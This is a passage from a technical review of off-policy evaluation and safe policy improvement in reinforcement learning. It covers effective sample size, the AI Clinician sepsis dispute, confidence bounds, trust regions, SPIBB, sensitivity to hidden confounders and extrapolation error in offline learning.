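For long trajectories, it isn't enough to check the logged situations for missing actions, because the target policy may reach situations that aren't in the log. In one of Rawat's experiments, a single behaviour policy randomised its actions enough to provide full overlap. The effective sample size was still only about 1.5 out of 500 trajectories, and fitted Q evaluation couldn't rank the candidate policies, with a correlation of −0.04 between estimated and true values. A log that mixed several past policies covered more situations, and the effective sample size rose to about 57 for the four candidates that resembled those policies.

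This result affects how to read the figures of Lee et al., whose proposed policy had an effective sample size of 1.9 out of 500. They point out that this is not a reliability threshold for their own estimates, which come from fitted Q evaluation and don't use these weights. They are right, but fitted Q evaluation also needs coverage, so the analyst has to check coverage another way.

An expert can also inspect individual records. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) mentions one method that flags the moments with the largest weights and another that displays selected trajectories. A physician may see that a heavily weighted patient was unusual, or that the new policy would withhold an essential drug.

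### How often are the warnings right?

Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested several of these warnings against known errors. The target policies treated a fixed share of people with the highest scores, such as the 20% of customers most likely to respond to an offer. Li used five datasets and simulated the logging, with no propensity below 0.02 and therefore no weight above 50. Each case combined a dataset, target policy, budget and logging policy, and was repeated ten times. Li counted importance sampling as failing in a case if its typical bias was more than 10% of the true or reference value.

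The agreement between the logging policy and the target policy mattered most. Li based the logging policy on one of three sets of scores. When the logging was least random, the median effective sample size was 56% of the records with the target policy's own scores, 42% with another model's scores and 19% with unrelated scores. Importance sampling failed in 8%, 13% and 32% of cases, in the same order. With the target policy's own scores, making the logging more random hardly changed the effective sample size.

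Across all 540 cases, the effective sample size predicted failures with an AUC of 0.85, so a random failed case had a lower effective sample size than a random successful one 85% of the time. Li then set a rule that flagged a case if the effective sample size was below 36% of the number of records or a measure of missing support was above 0.02. On new simulated outcomes, this rule flagged 21% of cases. Importance sampling failed in 52% of the flagged cases and 7% of the others. In 1,000 such cases, the rule would flag 210, about 100 of them wrongly, and miss about 55 of the 164 failures.

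The threshold did not carry over to a larger dataset. Its logs had a median of 5,000 records, compared with 336 in the previous test, and no case had a bias of 10%. With the bias limit lowered to 2%, the effective sample size again ranked the cases well, with an AUC of 0.91. An effective sample size that is a given percentage of the log is therefore less worrying in a large log than in a small one.

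Effective sample size was a much weaker warning of error within a single log, which is usually all an analyst has. Li ranked 12 target policies on each of 450 logs. The median correlation between effective sample size and error was −0.11, where −1 would be perfect, and the correlation was negative in only 58% of logs. The median was stronger, at −0.30, when the logging was least random and effective sample size varied more between targets. These results support using effective sample size to choose between logs, or to decide whether a log is worth using, but not to pick the most reliable estimate from a list of candidates.

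Li is an independent researcher working alone, and all the logs were artificial. The main patterns also appeared in records of 11,400 pairs of twins, where both twins' outcomes are known, but the thresholds again did not transfer.

### When the propensities are estimates

The results so far assume that the analyst knows the propensities. When Li replaced them with estimates, the failure rate of importance sampling rose from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%, depending on the model. By comparison, switching from the target policy's own scores to unrelated ones raised the rate from 2.8% to 11.7%. The doubly robust estimator hardly changed, because its reward model compensated for the errors. Li's logging policies were hard to reconstruct, since even the best estimates had a correlation of only 0.30 with the true propensities. The failure rate should rise less for a logging policy with simple rules.

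How well the effective sample size predicted failures also depended on the propensity model. With a flexible model based on decision trees, it still predicted them with an AUC of 0.84, but this model damaged the importance sampling estimates the most. With logistic regression the AUC was 0.54, little better than chance. With a model that gave everyone the same propensity it was 0.05, which means that cases that failed usually looked safer than cases that did not.

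To see how the warning can reverse, suppose a company wants to offer everyone a discount and has two logs of 1,000 customers. In the first log, each customer had a 50% chance of getting the discount. In the second, 900 customers had a 98% chance and the other 100 had a 2% chance. With the true propensities, the effective sample sizes are about 500 and 169, so the first log is better. An analyst who uses only the overall rate of discounts gives every discounted customer the same weight. The effective sample size is then the number of discounts, about 500 in the first log and 884 in the second. The second log now looks better, although only about two of its 100 customers with a 2% chance got the discount.

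The mean weight in this example is exactly 1, so that check doesn't reveal the error either. A calibration check, which compares predicted propensities with observed frequencies, would also find nothing wrong overall, because the predicted and observed discount rates are both 88.4%. The analyst would have to check calibration separately for different groups of customers.

Calibration can still expose bad propensity models. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) estimated the propensities of a chatbot's choices of tool and style, and reported average calibration errors of 0.157 and 0.050 respectively. An error of 0.15 matters a great deal for a rare action, because if the true propensity is 0.05 and the model estimates 0.20, the weight is a quarter of what it should be.

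Some studies assume the propensities. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Contextual Bandit Algorithms for Personalized News Recommendation* (Zhao, 2026) derives them from an assumed rule about the position of articles on a page. Most weights were close to 1, and Zhao concluded that the overlap was reasonable, but that conclusion depends on the accuracy of the assumed rule. *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) sensibly makes the effective sample size and the largest weights a condition for recommending a live test, but its demonstration relies on a simulated logging policy.

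### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute over these checks concerns a system that recommends sepsis treatments. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained it on intensive-care records from a hospital in Boston. The system sorted patients into 750 states and, every four hours, recommended one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if they died.

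Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the AI Clinician, chose the one with the highest lower confidence bound on held-out patients, and evaluated it on 79,073 admissions to other intensive-care units. Self-normalised importance sampling gave a median value of 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the physicians. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses had been close to the recommended ones. They called for clinical trials before any use.

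A policy that always takes its recommended action gives zero weight to any patient whose physician departed from it even once. To avoid this, the researchers evaluated a softened policy that takes the recommended action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 actions the remaining 1%. Every patient then has a weight above zero, but many of the weights are negligible. If the 1% is split evenly, a single disagreement over an action with a propensity of 0.3 multiplies a patient's weight by about 0.0014. The analyst therefore needs the effective sample size, because the number of patients with nonzero weights is no longer informative. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* used the same softening and did report an effective sample size.

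Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) described the problem in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, before the AI Clinician was published. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal worked on both projects. The 2018 group trained a similar sepsis policy on the same database, without softening it. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had a nonzero weight. Those patients had stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the physicians' most common action left only 167 patients with a nonzero weight. These are simple counts of patients, so effective sample sizes calculated with the usual formula could be lower. The equivalent count for the AI Clinician may differ.

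One of Gottesman and colleagues' estimators ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others. For that policy, the estimator gave weight only to patients who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and they were less ill to begin with. Gottesman and colleagues also tested the method of comparing doses with mortality. Mortality was lowest among patients who received close to the dose their trained policy recommended, but the same was true for a random policy and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so the pattern is not evidence that a policy is good.

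In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that in most of the AI Clinician's 500 versions, giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the physicians' treatment. In their view, the AI Clinician could avoid being evaluated on difficult patients by recommending treatments that their physicians had not given. They built their own version from the records of 5,366 patients and showed a case in which it recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure.

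Komorowski and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the estimate for giving no drugs reflects only the healthiest patients, but argued that this problem doesn't affect the estimate for the AI Clinician, which recommends vasopressors more often than physicians do. In 513 of the 750 states, physicians had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used different patients and a different model, and that one patient's record proves little. They called the system "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

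The objection to the re-creation is fair, because a different model's failure isn't evidence about the original. The 5% figure is weaker support because it concerns single decisions. Even if physicians had followed the recommendation half the time, they would have followed it 13 times in a row for only about one patient in 8,000. A policy that recommends plenty of drugs can also be evaluated mostly on short, mild cases, as the 25 patients in the earlier study suggest. The dispute therefore leaves open whether the AI Clinician would help patients, and a retrospective estimate with so few matching trajectories can't answer that question.

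One solution is to evaluate a less ambitious policy. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* evaluated a policy that gave advice on low blood pressure only where several treatments seemed reasonable for similar patients. The policy's effective sample sizes were between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice.

### Why an unrecorded cause leaves no trace

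Some confounding comes from information that is in the chart but not in the data the policy uses. Jeter and colleagues note that the AI Clinician's four-hour averages can hide a crisis. A patient's blood pressure may collapse and a vasopressor may restore it, but the average may look normal, as if the physician had treated a healthy patient. An analyst can look for this by adding the lost detail or changing the summary. When Gottesman and colleagues repeatedly sorted patients into 100 groups from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatments.

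No such test works for information that nobody recorded. Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the chart, but half are severely ill in a way that only the physician at the bedside can see. Physicians give a drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. The drug reduces mortality from 40% to 30% in severe patients and from 10% to 5% in mild ones.

| | Patients | Deaths | Mortality in the log | Mortality if everyone were treated this way |
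|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 500 | 125 | 25% | 17.5% |
| No drug | 500 | 80 | 16% | 25% |

The drug looks harmful in the log, although it helps both groups, yet every check gives a good result. Half the patients received the drug, so the propensity is 0.5 given everything in the chart, and a fitted model would be perfectly calibrated. For a policy that never gives the drug, the mean weight is 1, the largest weight is 2 and the effective sample size is 500. The different estimators would also all predict a mortality of 16%.

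As with the message service's regular customers, the same log could also arise if the patients were all alike and the drug itself raised mortality from 16% to 25%. Every check is calculated from the log and the target policy, so it gives the same result under either explanation. A randomised trial could distinguish the two. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to work with clinicians to find out whether the records contain everything that guides treatment. If they don't, the hospital can start recording what is missing, but the existing log will still lack it.

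## How can the risk of switching to a new policy be bounded?

Warning signs help an analyst decide whether to trust an estimate, but they don't show how badly the new policy might do. To bound that risk, she needs a guarantee, such as "with 95% confidence, the new policy's value is at least 0.52". Every guarantee depends on assumptions, and the main kinds differ in what they assume and in how much they allow the policy to change.

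### A lower bound on value

Suppose the message service wants to send B to 20% of users instead of 10%. From its log of 10,000 users, it estimates the current policy's value at 0.52 and, using importance sampling, the new policy's value at 0.54. To get a lower confidence bound, it subtracts a margin from the new policy's estimate, large enough that the bound exceeds the true value in at most a fraction δ = 0.05 of possible logs.

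Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, compare several ways to calculate the margin. Let X be a record's weighted reward, b the largest value X can take, and n the number of records. Hoeffding's inequality gives

value ≥ average of X − b × √(log(1/δ) / (2n)).

The largest weighted reward is 2, for a user who received B and responded. The margin is therefore 2 × √(3.00 / 20,000), or about 0.024, and the bound is 0.516. That is below 0.52, so the service can't rule out a loss.

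Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of X. The empirical Bernstein inequality also uses the variance of X in the log, V:

value ≥ average of X − √(2 × V × log(2/δ) / n) − 7 × b × log(2/δ) / (3 × (n − 1)).

Here V is about 0.344. The two margins are 0.016 and 0.002, so the bound is about 0.522, just above the old value.

However, the 0.52 is also an estimate from the same log, so it is better to bound the difference between the policies directly. Each record gets a score of (w − 1) × r, where w is its weight and r its reward. A response to B scores 1, a response to A scores −0.11, and everything else scores 0. The average score is 0.02 and the empirical Bernstein margin is 0.008, so the new policy is better by at least 0.012. The margin is smaller because much of the chance variation in responses affects both estimates equally, so it cancels in the difference.

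### Why long sequences make the bound empty

The largest possible weight is 2 for one message and doubles with each further message. The next table shows lower bounds for 10,000 logged sequences of daily messages, with value measured as responses per message. The true value is 0.54 in every case.

| Bound | 1 message | 5 messages | 10 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.516 | 0.148 | −12.0 |
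| Empirical Bernstein | 0.522 | 0.497 | −0.36 |
| Empirical Bernstein, weighted rewards capped at 10 | 0.522 | 0.515 | 0.506 |

A negative lower bound is useless because a value can't be negative. Each extra message doubles Hoeffding's margin, and offsetting that takes four times as much data. At ten messages, the estimate's standard error is still only about 0.008, but the bound fails because the formula allows for a weight of 1,024. The log will almost certainly contain no weight that large.

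Thomas and colleagues avoid this by replacing every weighted reward above a cap c with c itself. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the value, and c replaces b in the formula. A high cap makes the margin large, while a low one removes too much of the value. The analyst must not use the same records to choose the cap and compute the bound, so the researchers set aside a twentieth of the data for choosing the cap.

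They tested the method on mountain car, a simulated task in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. With 100,000 trajectories of up to 20 decisions, the new policy's estimated value was 0.191 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest in the log was about 316. Hoeffding's lower bound on the policy's value was −5,831,000, and the empirical Bernstein lower bound was −129,703. Capping the weighted returns at about 100 gave a lower bound of 0.154.

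A second test used an advertising simulator that Adobe had fitted to data from a large company's website. Over 20 decisions, the old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one averaged 0.086. With two million trajectories, the 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just enough to establish an improvement. With five million, it rose to 0.0803. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could collect that much data in weeks, which few hospitals could do.

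Capping the weights has limited benefit. With 100 daily messages, much of the new policy's value comes from sequences whose weights are far above any useful cap, and no cap gives a bound much above 0.2.

The capped bound assumes correct propensities, independent trajectories, nonnegative rewards and an unchanged environment. It does not need full overlap, because importance sampling tends to underestimate the new policy's value when the log lacks actions that policy might take.

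### Several candidates and repeated checks

A 95% bound is wrong up to 5% of the time, so testing many policies on the same log is risky. If 20 candidates are all slightly worse than the old policy, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass 64% of the time. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh solve this by splitting the log. Their algorithm uses a fifth of the trajectories to pick one candidate and the rest to test it once. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns no policy.

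Another solution is a bound that holds for every candidate at once. For 100 candidates, the analyst can divide δ by 100, which raises the Hoeffding margin in the message example from 0.024 to 0.039. This doesn't work for a neural network, which has infinitely many possible settings. PAC-Bayesian bounds handle that case by considering a random choice of policy. Before seeing the log, the analyst picks a distribution P over policies, perhaps centred on the old one. She may then use the log to pick any other distribution Q, and with probability at least 1 − δ the average value of policies drawn from Q is at least their average estimate minus

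b × √((KL divergence of Q from P + log(2√n / δ)) / (2n)).

In the message example, the margin is 0.043 for a divergence of 1 and 0.060 for a divergence of 10. The margin grows as the analyst moves away from the policies she favoured in advance, regardless of how many policies she could have chosen.

Repeated checks cause a similar problem. If the service recalculates the bound every day and switches as soon as it exceeds 0.52, it gets a new chance to be wrong each day. An anytime-valid bound holds at all the checks simultaneously, so the analyst can stop whenever she likes. The simplest version allows an error probability of δ / (k × (k + 1)) at check k, because these probabilities never add up to more than δ. If the service reaches 10,000 users at its tenth check, this correction lowers the empirical Bernstein bound on the new policy's value from 0.522 to 0.512, but the bound on the difference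 is still positive, at about 0.007. Confidence sequences give the same protection, usually with smaller margins.

### A range for one patient

A policy can have good results on average but bad results for some people. Conformal prediction gives a range for a single outcome instead of an average. The analyst measures the model's prediction errors on records not used to fit it, then extends the range far enough on either side of a new prediction to cover, say, 90% of those errors.

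Suppose a model's predictions of hospital stays are always wrong by two days for treatment A and by five days for treatment B. If 90% of logged patients received A, a range of plus or minus two days covers 90% of the log. Under a policy that gives B to 80% of patients, the same range would cover only 20%. Weighting each logged error by its importance weight corrects this and widens the range to plus or minus five days. This correction depends on the same propensities and overlap as importance sampling. The 90% coverage is an average over patients, so the range may fail more often for a particular group.

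### Limiting the size of the change

Instead of estimating the new policy's value from weighted rewards, one can limit how far it departs from the old policy. The starting point is the performance difference lemma, which Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, take from work by Kakade and Langford in 2002. The advantage of an action is how much more total reward the old policy would earn if it took that action once and then continued as usual. With discount γ, the lemma is

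new value − old value = (average advantage under the new policy's occupancy distribution) / (1 − γ).

For the maintenance crew, keeping a good machine has an advantage of 1.32. Replacing a worn one has an advantage of −0.06, since the crew would probably replace it at the next inspection anyway. The target policy spends 69% of its discounted time on the first action and 31% on the second, so the average advantage is about 0.89. This equals the improvement from −0.35 to 0.53 per period, apart from rounding.

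The lemma is exact, but it requires the new policy's occupancy distribution, which the log does not contain. If the analyst uses the crew's mix of machines instead, she predicts a gain of 1.25 per period, about 40% too high. Schulman and colleagues call this kind of prediction a surrogate. It is accurate for very small changes in policy because the old and new policies then visit nearly the same situations.

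Conservative policy iteration, also by Kakade and Langford, keeps the change small by mixing the policies. At each decision, the mixture follows the new policy with probability α and the old one otherwise. Its value is at least

surrogate value − 2 × ε × γ × α² / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the new policy's largest average advantage in any situation, ignoring the sign. For the machines, γ is 0.9 and ε is 1.32. The guaranteed gain is greatest when the crew follows the target policy at 2.6% of inspections. It is then 0.017 per period, about 2% of what a complete switch would bring. The mixture would really gain about 0.033, so the bound is not far off for such a small change, but it can't justify a large one.

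Schulman and colleagues extended the result to any pair of policies. Let α now be the largest total variation distance between the policies' action probabilities in any situation, and ε the largest advantage of any action, again ignoring the sign. The trust-region bound is

new value ≥ surrogate value − 4 × ε × γ × α² / (1 − γ)².

The penalty contains a square because the surrogate correctly accounts for the first time the policies disagree, so errors come only from trajectories where they disagree more than once.

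Suppose the discount is 0.99, so that rewards about 100 steps ahead still matter, and the policies differ by at most 0.01 in any situation. The penalty is then 4 × 0.99 × 0.01² / 0.01² = 3.96 times the largest advantage. Even if every change moved probability from the worst possible action to the best, the surrogate gain would be at most 2 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 2 times the largest advantage, so the bound can't guarantee any improvement from a policy that differs by 0.01 everywhere. To guarantee any improvement, the difference has to be below about 0.005. The guarantee is largest when the difference is about 0.0025, or one decision in 400, where it is at most about a quarter of the largest advantage.

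Schulman and colleagues note that the penalty from their theory would make the steps "very small" in practice, so their algorithm, TRPO, instead limits the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. They set this limit to 0.01 in their robot experiments, which allows an average total variation distance of up to 0.07. If the policies differed by that much in every situation, the penalty at a discount of 0.99 would be about 198 times the largest advantage.

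TRPO nevertheless worked well. It learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, while a similar method with a fixed penalty failed to make the hopper and walker move forward. But TRPO collects new data after every update, so it can correct a bad step. A company or hospital that makes one large switch based on an old log lacks this protection. The theory also assumes that the advantages are known exactly.

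Later work improved the bound, but it still depends on small changes to the policy. An analyst can't check a maximum over all situations from a log, because the log may not include them all. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) gives a worst-case result that uses the average divergence over situations the old policy visits. *Value Enhancement of Reinforcement Learning via Efficient and Robust Trust Region Optimization* (2023) proves that the surrogate's error is at most a constant times the square of the average difference. This is tighter than the original, but the analyst doesn't know the constant, and the proof requires every starting situation to have some minimum probability. Researchers who train language models still use the original bound to justify small updates, as in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents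 with Stable Optimization* (2026).

### Keeping the old policy where the log is thin

A trust region limits how much the policy can change everywhere, even where the log has plenty of data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents a method, SPIBB, that limits the change only where data are scarce.

1. The analyst counts how often each action appears in each situation and sets a threshold N.
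2. If an action appears fewer than N times in a situation, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability for it.
3. The remaining probability in that situation goes to whichever well-sampled action has the highest estimated value.

Suppose the maintenance log has 1,000 inspections in the earlier proportions. The crew kept good machines 95 times and replaced them 858 times, and kept worn machines 5 times and replaced them 42 times. With a threshold of 50, SPIBB produces a policy that always keeps good machines but follows the crew's behaviour on worn ones. This policy earns 0.527 per period, compared with 0.534 for the target policy. With a threshold of 100, keeping good machines also counts as rare, so the new policy is the same as the crew's.

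The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is lower than the old one's by at most

(4 × Vmax / (1 − γ)) × √((2/N) × log(2 × k × m × 2^k / δ)) − estimated improvement,

where k is the number of distinct situations, m is the number of actions, and Vmax is the largest total discounted reward, ignoring the sign. It assumes that k is finite, that the analyst knows the old policy and that the old policy produced the log.

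A useful guarantee requires a very high threshold. For the two-condition machine, with δ = 0.05 and Vmax = 10, ruling out a loss requires a threshold of about 27,000. The crew kept a good machine in only 9.5% of the logged inspections, so the analyst would need about 280,000 inspections to justify a change that looks obvious after 1,000.

Laroche and colleagues used much lower thresholds in their experiments. In one, an agent had to cross a grid of 25 squares and moved in the intended direction only 75% of the time. The old policy had a value of 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. The researchers generated 100,000 logs for each test, trained a policy on each log, and measured the average result and the average of the worst 1%. Ordinary training improved on the old policy on average but often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even with large logs. This happened because the old policy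 took some actions so rarely that the log contained only one or two examples of them, and a lucky outcome made those actions look excellent.

SPIBB mostly avoided this, and its results in the worst 1% were close to or above the old policy's value. With a threshold of 20, one of the values tested on the grid, the formula only limits the loss to about 128, although no policy on that grid can have a value above 1. The experiments are good evidence that the rule works on such problems, but the proven limit is too loose to explain why it works with so little data.

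A competing method, which subtracts a penalty for rarely tried actions, did as well on average, but only within a narrow range of penalties. A slightly larger penalty kept the agent in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of moving toward the goal. When the old policy was poor, ordinary training beat SPIBB on small logs because almost any change was an improvement. When the old policy was very good, only SPIBB avoided serious losses.

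Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that may lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it. This variant has no safety guarantee, yet it was usually safer and performed better than the version with a proven guarantee. A policy tends to choose actions that are better than average, so an action it rarely takes is often bad. The advantage disappeared when a random policy produced the log. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one and reports better safety and better average results than SPIBB.

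For situations that never repeat exactly, SPIBB can replace counts with a measure of how many similar situations the log contains. In a test on a simulated helicopter with nine actions, a standard neural-network method produced a policy much worse than the old one, while SPIBB improved both the average and the worst 10% of results once the threshold reached 8. The test measured similarity by the distance between positions and speeds, which makes sense for a helicopter, but a suitable distance would be harder to define for patient records.

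### Allowing for a hidden cause

All the guarantees so far assume that no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome. If one might, an analyst can assume a limit on its influence and calculate the worst case within that limit. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis.

One common limit concerns odds, meaning the probability of an action divided by the probability of not taking it. Let p be the propensity based on what the log records. The analyst assumes that knowing the hidden cause would multiply or divide the odds by at most Γ. The correct weight for a patient who received the action is then between

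1 + (1/p − 1) / Γ and 1 + (1/p − 1) × Γ.

She finds the worst case by giving large weights to bad outcomes and small weights to good ones, while keeping the sum of the weights equal to the number of patients.

In the drug example from the previous section, mortality was 25% among the 500 patients who received the drug and 16% among the 500 who didn't. The propensity was 0.5 for everyone. The next table shows what mortality could be if everyone or nobody received the drug, ignoring sampling error.

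| Γ | Physicians' true chance of giving the drug | Mortality, everyone treated | Mortality, nobody treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| 1.25 | 44% to 56% | 22.5% to 28.1% | 14.4% to 18.0% |
| 1.56 | 39% to 61% | 20.5% to 32.0% | 13.1% to 20.5% |
| 4 | 20% to 80% | 15.6% to 53.1% | 10.0% to 40.0% |

The drug looks harmful until Γ reaches about 1.56, when the two ranges meet and the drug may have no effect. The log would be the same, for instance, if 205 of the 1,000 patients would die with or without the drug, and physicians gave it to 61% of them and 47% of the others. In the original example, physicians treated 80% of the severely ill and 20% of the rest, so Γ was 4. The true mortality rates, 17.5% with the drug and 25% without, both lie within the ranges in the last row.

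The analyst cannot learn the right value of Γ from the log, but she can ask physicians whether something they see at the bedside could change their probability of choosing a treatment from 50% to 61%. She can also remove a recorded factor, such as blood pressure, and measure how much the odds of treatment change. If an unrecorded factor only as influential as blood pressure would reverse the conclusion, the log does not justify changing the treatment.

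Over many decisions, the ranges quickly become too wide to use. With Γ = 1.56 and a propensity of 0.5, a single weight can be 1.28 times too low. Over 13 decisions, the average length of a stay in Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis data, these errors can multiply to a factor of 25. The analyst can narrow the ranges by assuming that the hidden cause stays the same throughout a stay, but then she has to defend that assumption too.

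### Allowing for a changed environment

Distributionally robust evaluation applies the same idea to the environment. The analyst considers every distribution of outcomes within a stated distance of the one in the log and reports the lowest value the policy could have. If the distance is a KL divergence of at most ρ from the logged distribution, the worst average reward is the largest value, over all positive numbers λ, of

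−λ × log(average of exp(−r/λ)) − λ × ρ.

If B has a response rate of 0.70, a limit of ρ = 0.023 allows the rate to fall to 0.60, as it did when a competitor began to send similar messages. The analyst can therefore choose ρ by looking at how much response rates have changed in the past, but the bound only protects against changes of a size that she considered possible.

The old policy would also face the changed environment. If the competitor reduces the response rates of A and B by the same amount, B is still the better message. Comparing the new policy's worst case with the old policy's past results would make the service reject B for a problem that both messages share. The service should instead calculate the worst case for the difference between the two policies.

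Small changes in the environment can have large effects over long horizons. Suppose each transition differs from the logged environment by a total variation distance of at most 0.01, and the discount is 0.99. By the side-by-side argument used for copied policies, a trajectory in the changed environment may spend about half of its discounted time away from the matching trajectory in the logged environment. In the worst case, the policy loses all the reward in that half.

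When the only change is in who uses the service, the analyst can often measure that change. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift* (Uehara, Kato and Yasui, 2020) covers the case where she has a log of the old population and descriptions of people in the new one, but not their outcomes. She multiplies each record's importance weight by that kind of person's share of the new population divided by their share of the old one. If new users rise from 5% to 20% of the total, their records count four times as much and those of established users count 0.84 times as much. The method combines these weights with a reward model, as the doubly robust estimator does. With enough data, it gives an accurate estimate but not a worst-case bound, and it assumes that people of the same kind respond as they did before.

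### Are the guarantees worth having?

For long sequences of decisions, the evidence largely supports the criticism that all these guarantees are either too loose to use or based on assumptions that nobody can test. In a simulation by Thomas and colleagues, the capped bound was set to be wrong at most 5% of the time but was never wrong in 100,000 trials, so it was far more cautious than necessary. A bootstrap bound, which is computed by repeatedly resampling the log to measure how much the estimate varies, was wrong about 5% of the time, as intended. On the mountain car task, it could justify a better policy with as few as 50 trajectories, while the capped bound needed several hundred. But the bootstrap has no strict guarantee for a log of limited size, and it can't account for large weights that don't appear in the log.

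*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) also gives up strict guarantees, using learned models of the environment to get tighter bounds from less data. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) addresses language models, whose long responses make importance weights useless. Its method gives more weight to logged responses that are close in meaning to the new model's, and the paper proves that under certain conditions the estimate approaches the true value as the data grow. This guarantee is weaker than a confidence bound because it doesn't limit the error of an estimate from any particular log.

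The objection is much less convincing for short horizons. The message service chose its messages at random and recorded the propensities, so it knows from its own software that its main assumption holds. A log of 10,000 users was then enough to establish a gain of at least 0.012. A service that wants a guarantee can also keep the weights low by proposing a smaller change or randomising more beforehand.

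A loose lower bound is safe in one respect, because the mistake it leads people to make is keeping the old policy when they should have switched. How much harm this does depends on the old policy. If it is a good treatment, waiting for more data may be sensible. But if patients are dying under it, keeping it is also a risk, and a bound on the new policy's value alone is not enough to determine which risk is greater.

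The assumption that the environment stays the same is the hardest to defend. Thomas and colleagues point out that if it fails, the strict bound becomes approximate, like the bootstrap bound, and its advantage may matter little. Randomising the old policy's decisions does not solve this problem, but a staged release can reveal how people react to the new policy while it affects only a few of them.

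## What goes wrong when a policy is trained on another policy's data?

The bounds in the previous section mostly apply to a policy that has already been chosen. Training on a log searches many policies for the one with the best estimate, which tends to select policies whose estimates are too high.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a log contains ten records of each of 100 actions, and every action has a 50% chance of success. Some actions will have higher success rates in the log by luck, and the highest will be about 87% on average. If a learner chooses the action with the highest rate, its estimated success rate will be about 87%, but its true rate will be 50%. Each of the 100 estimates is unbiased, and the error comes only from picking the highest. Smith and Winkler described this in 2006 as the optimiser's curse. The highest estimate falls to about 62% with 100 records per action, and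 to about 54% with 1,000.

The curse is worse when some actions are logged far more often than others. Suppose the log also has 1,000 records of another action, which succeeds 60% of the time. Its estimated success rate will be close to 60%, but at least one of the 100 rarely logged actions will almost certainly have succeeded in seven or more of its ten records. The learner picks that action, which really succeeds 50% of the time, although the log contained good evidence for a better choice.

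Evaluating a policy on the log used to choose it repeats the error. Li tested two ways to avoid this for rules that treat a fixed share of people. Fitting only the reward model on separate records made the estimates more optimistic than those from the ordinary doubly robust estimator. Training each rule on one part of the log and evaluating it on another reduced the bias by 58% to 92% in eight simulated settings, seven of which used the same people's characteristics. But this method estimates how well the training procedure does on average, which isn't quite the value of the final policy trained on the whole log.

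### How value updates spread the error

Offline reinforcement learning often uses Q-learning, which resembles fitted Q evaluation but has no fixed target policy. It sets the value of each logged action to

reward + γ × (highest predicted value of any action in the next situation).

The optimiser's curse applies at every decision, because each one takes the highest prediction. If ten decisions in a row each offer 100 actions like those above, the predicted total reward is about 8.7, while the true total is 5.

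The problem is worse for actions with no records, because a neural network still predicts a value for them. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting error extrapolation error and give three causes. The log may lack the action, it may contain too few outcomes to show what usually follows, or the network may have been trained mostly on situations and actions that are rare under the new policy.

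Such errors can feed on themselves. Suppose the logged action earns 1 at every step, γ is 0.99, and the true value of continuing is therefore 100. If the network always predicts 10% more for some unlogged action than for the logged one, each update computes

new value = 1 + 0.99 × 1.1 × old value.

Since 0.99 × 1.1 is greater than 1, the value grows without limit. Starting from zero, it reaches about 57,000 after 100 updates and 286 million after 200. A larger log of the same kind wouldn't help. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) restates a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which fitted values diverge even with unlimited data and a model that can represent the true values exactly.

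An offline learner can't correct such errors by trying the overrated actions. Fujimoto and colleagues showed how much this matters by training agents to control a simulated hopping robot with DDPG, a standard method for continuous actions. In their cleanest experiment, two DDPG agents learned from the same data as it was collected, but only one controlled the robot. The other agent did worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable.

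The researchers also trained an offline agent on a million varied steps from an earlier training run, and another on a million steps from an expert. Both did worse than the agents that had produced the data. The one trained on expert data soon stopped acting like the expert because it estimated higher returns for actions the expert had never taken.

### Staying near the logged actions

The first remedy is to restrict the policy to actions like those in the log. Fujimoto and colleagues called their version batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ).

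1. A generative model learns to produce actions that resemble the logged ones in a given situation.
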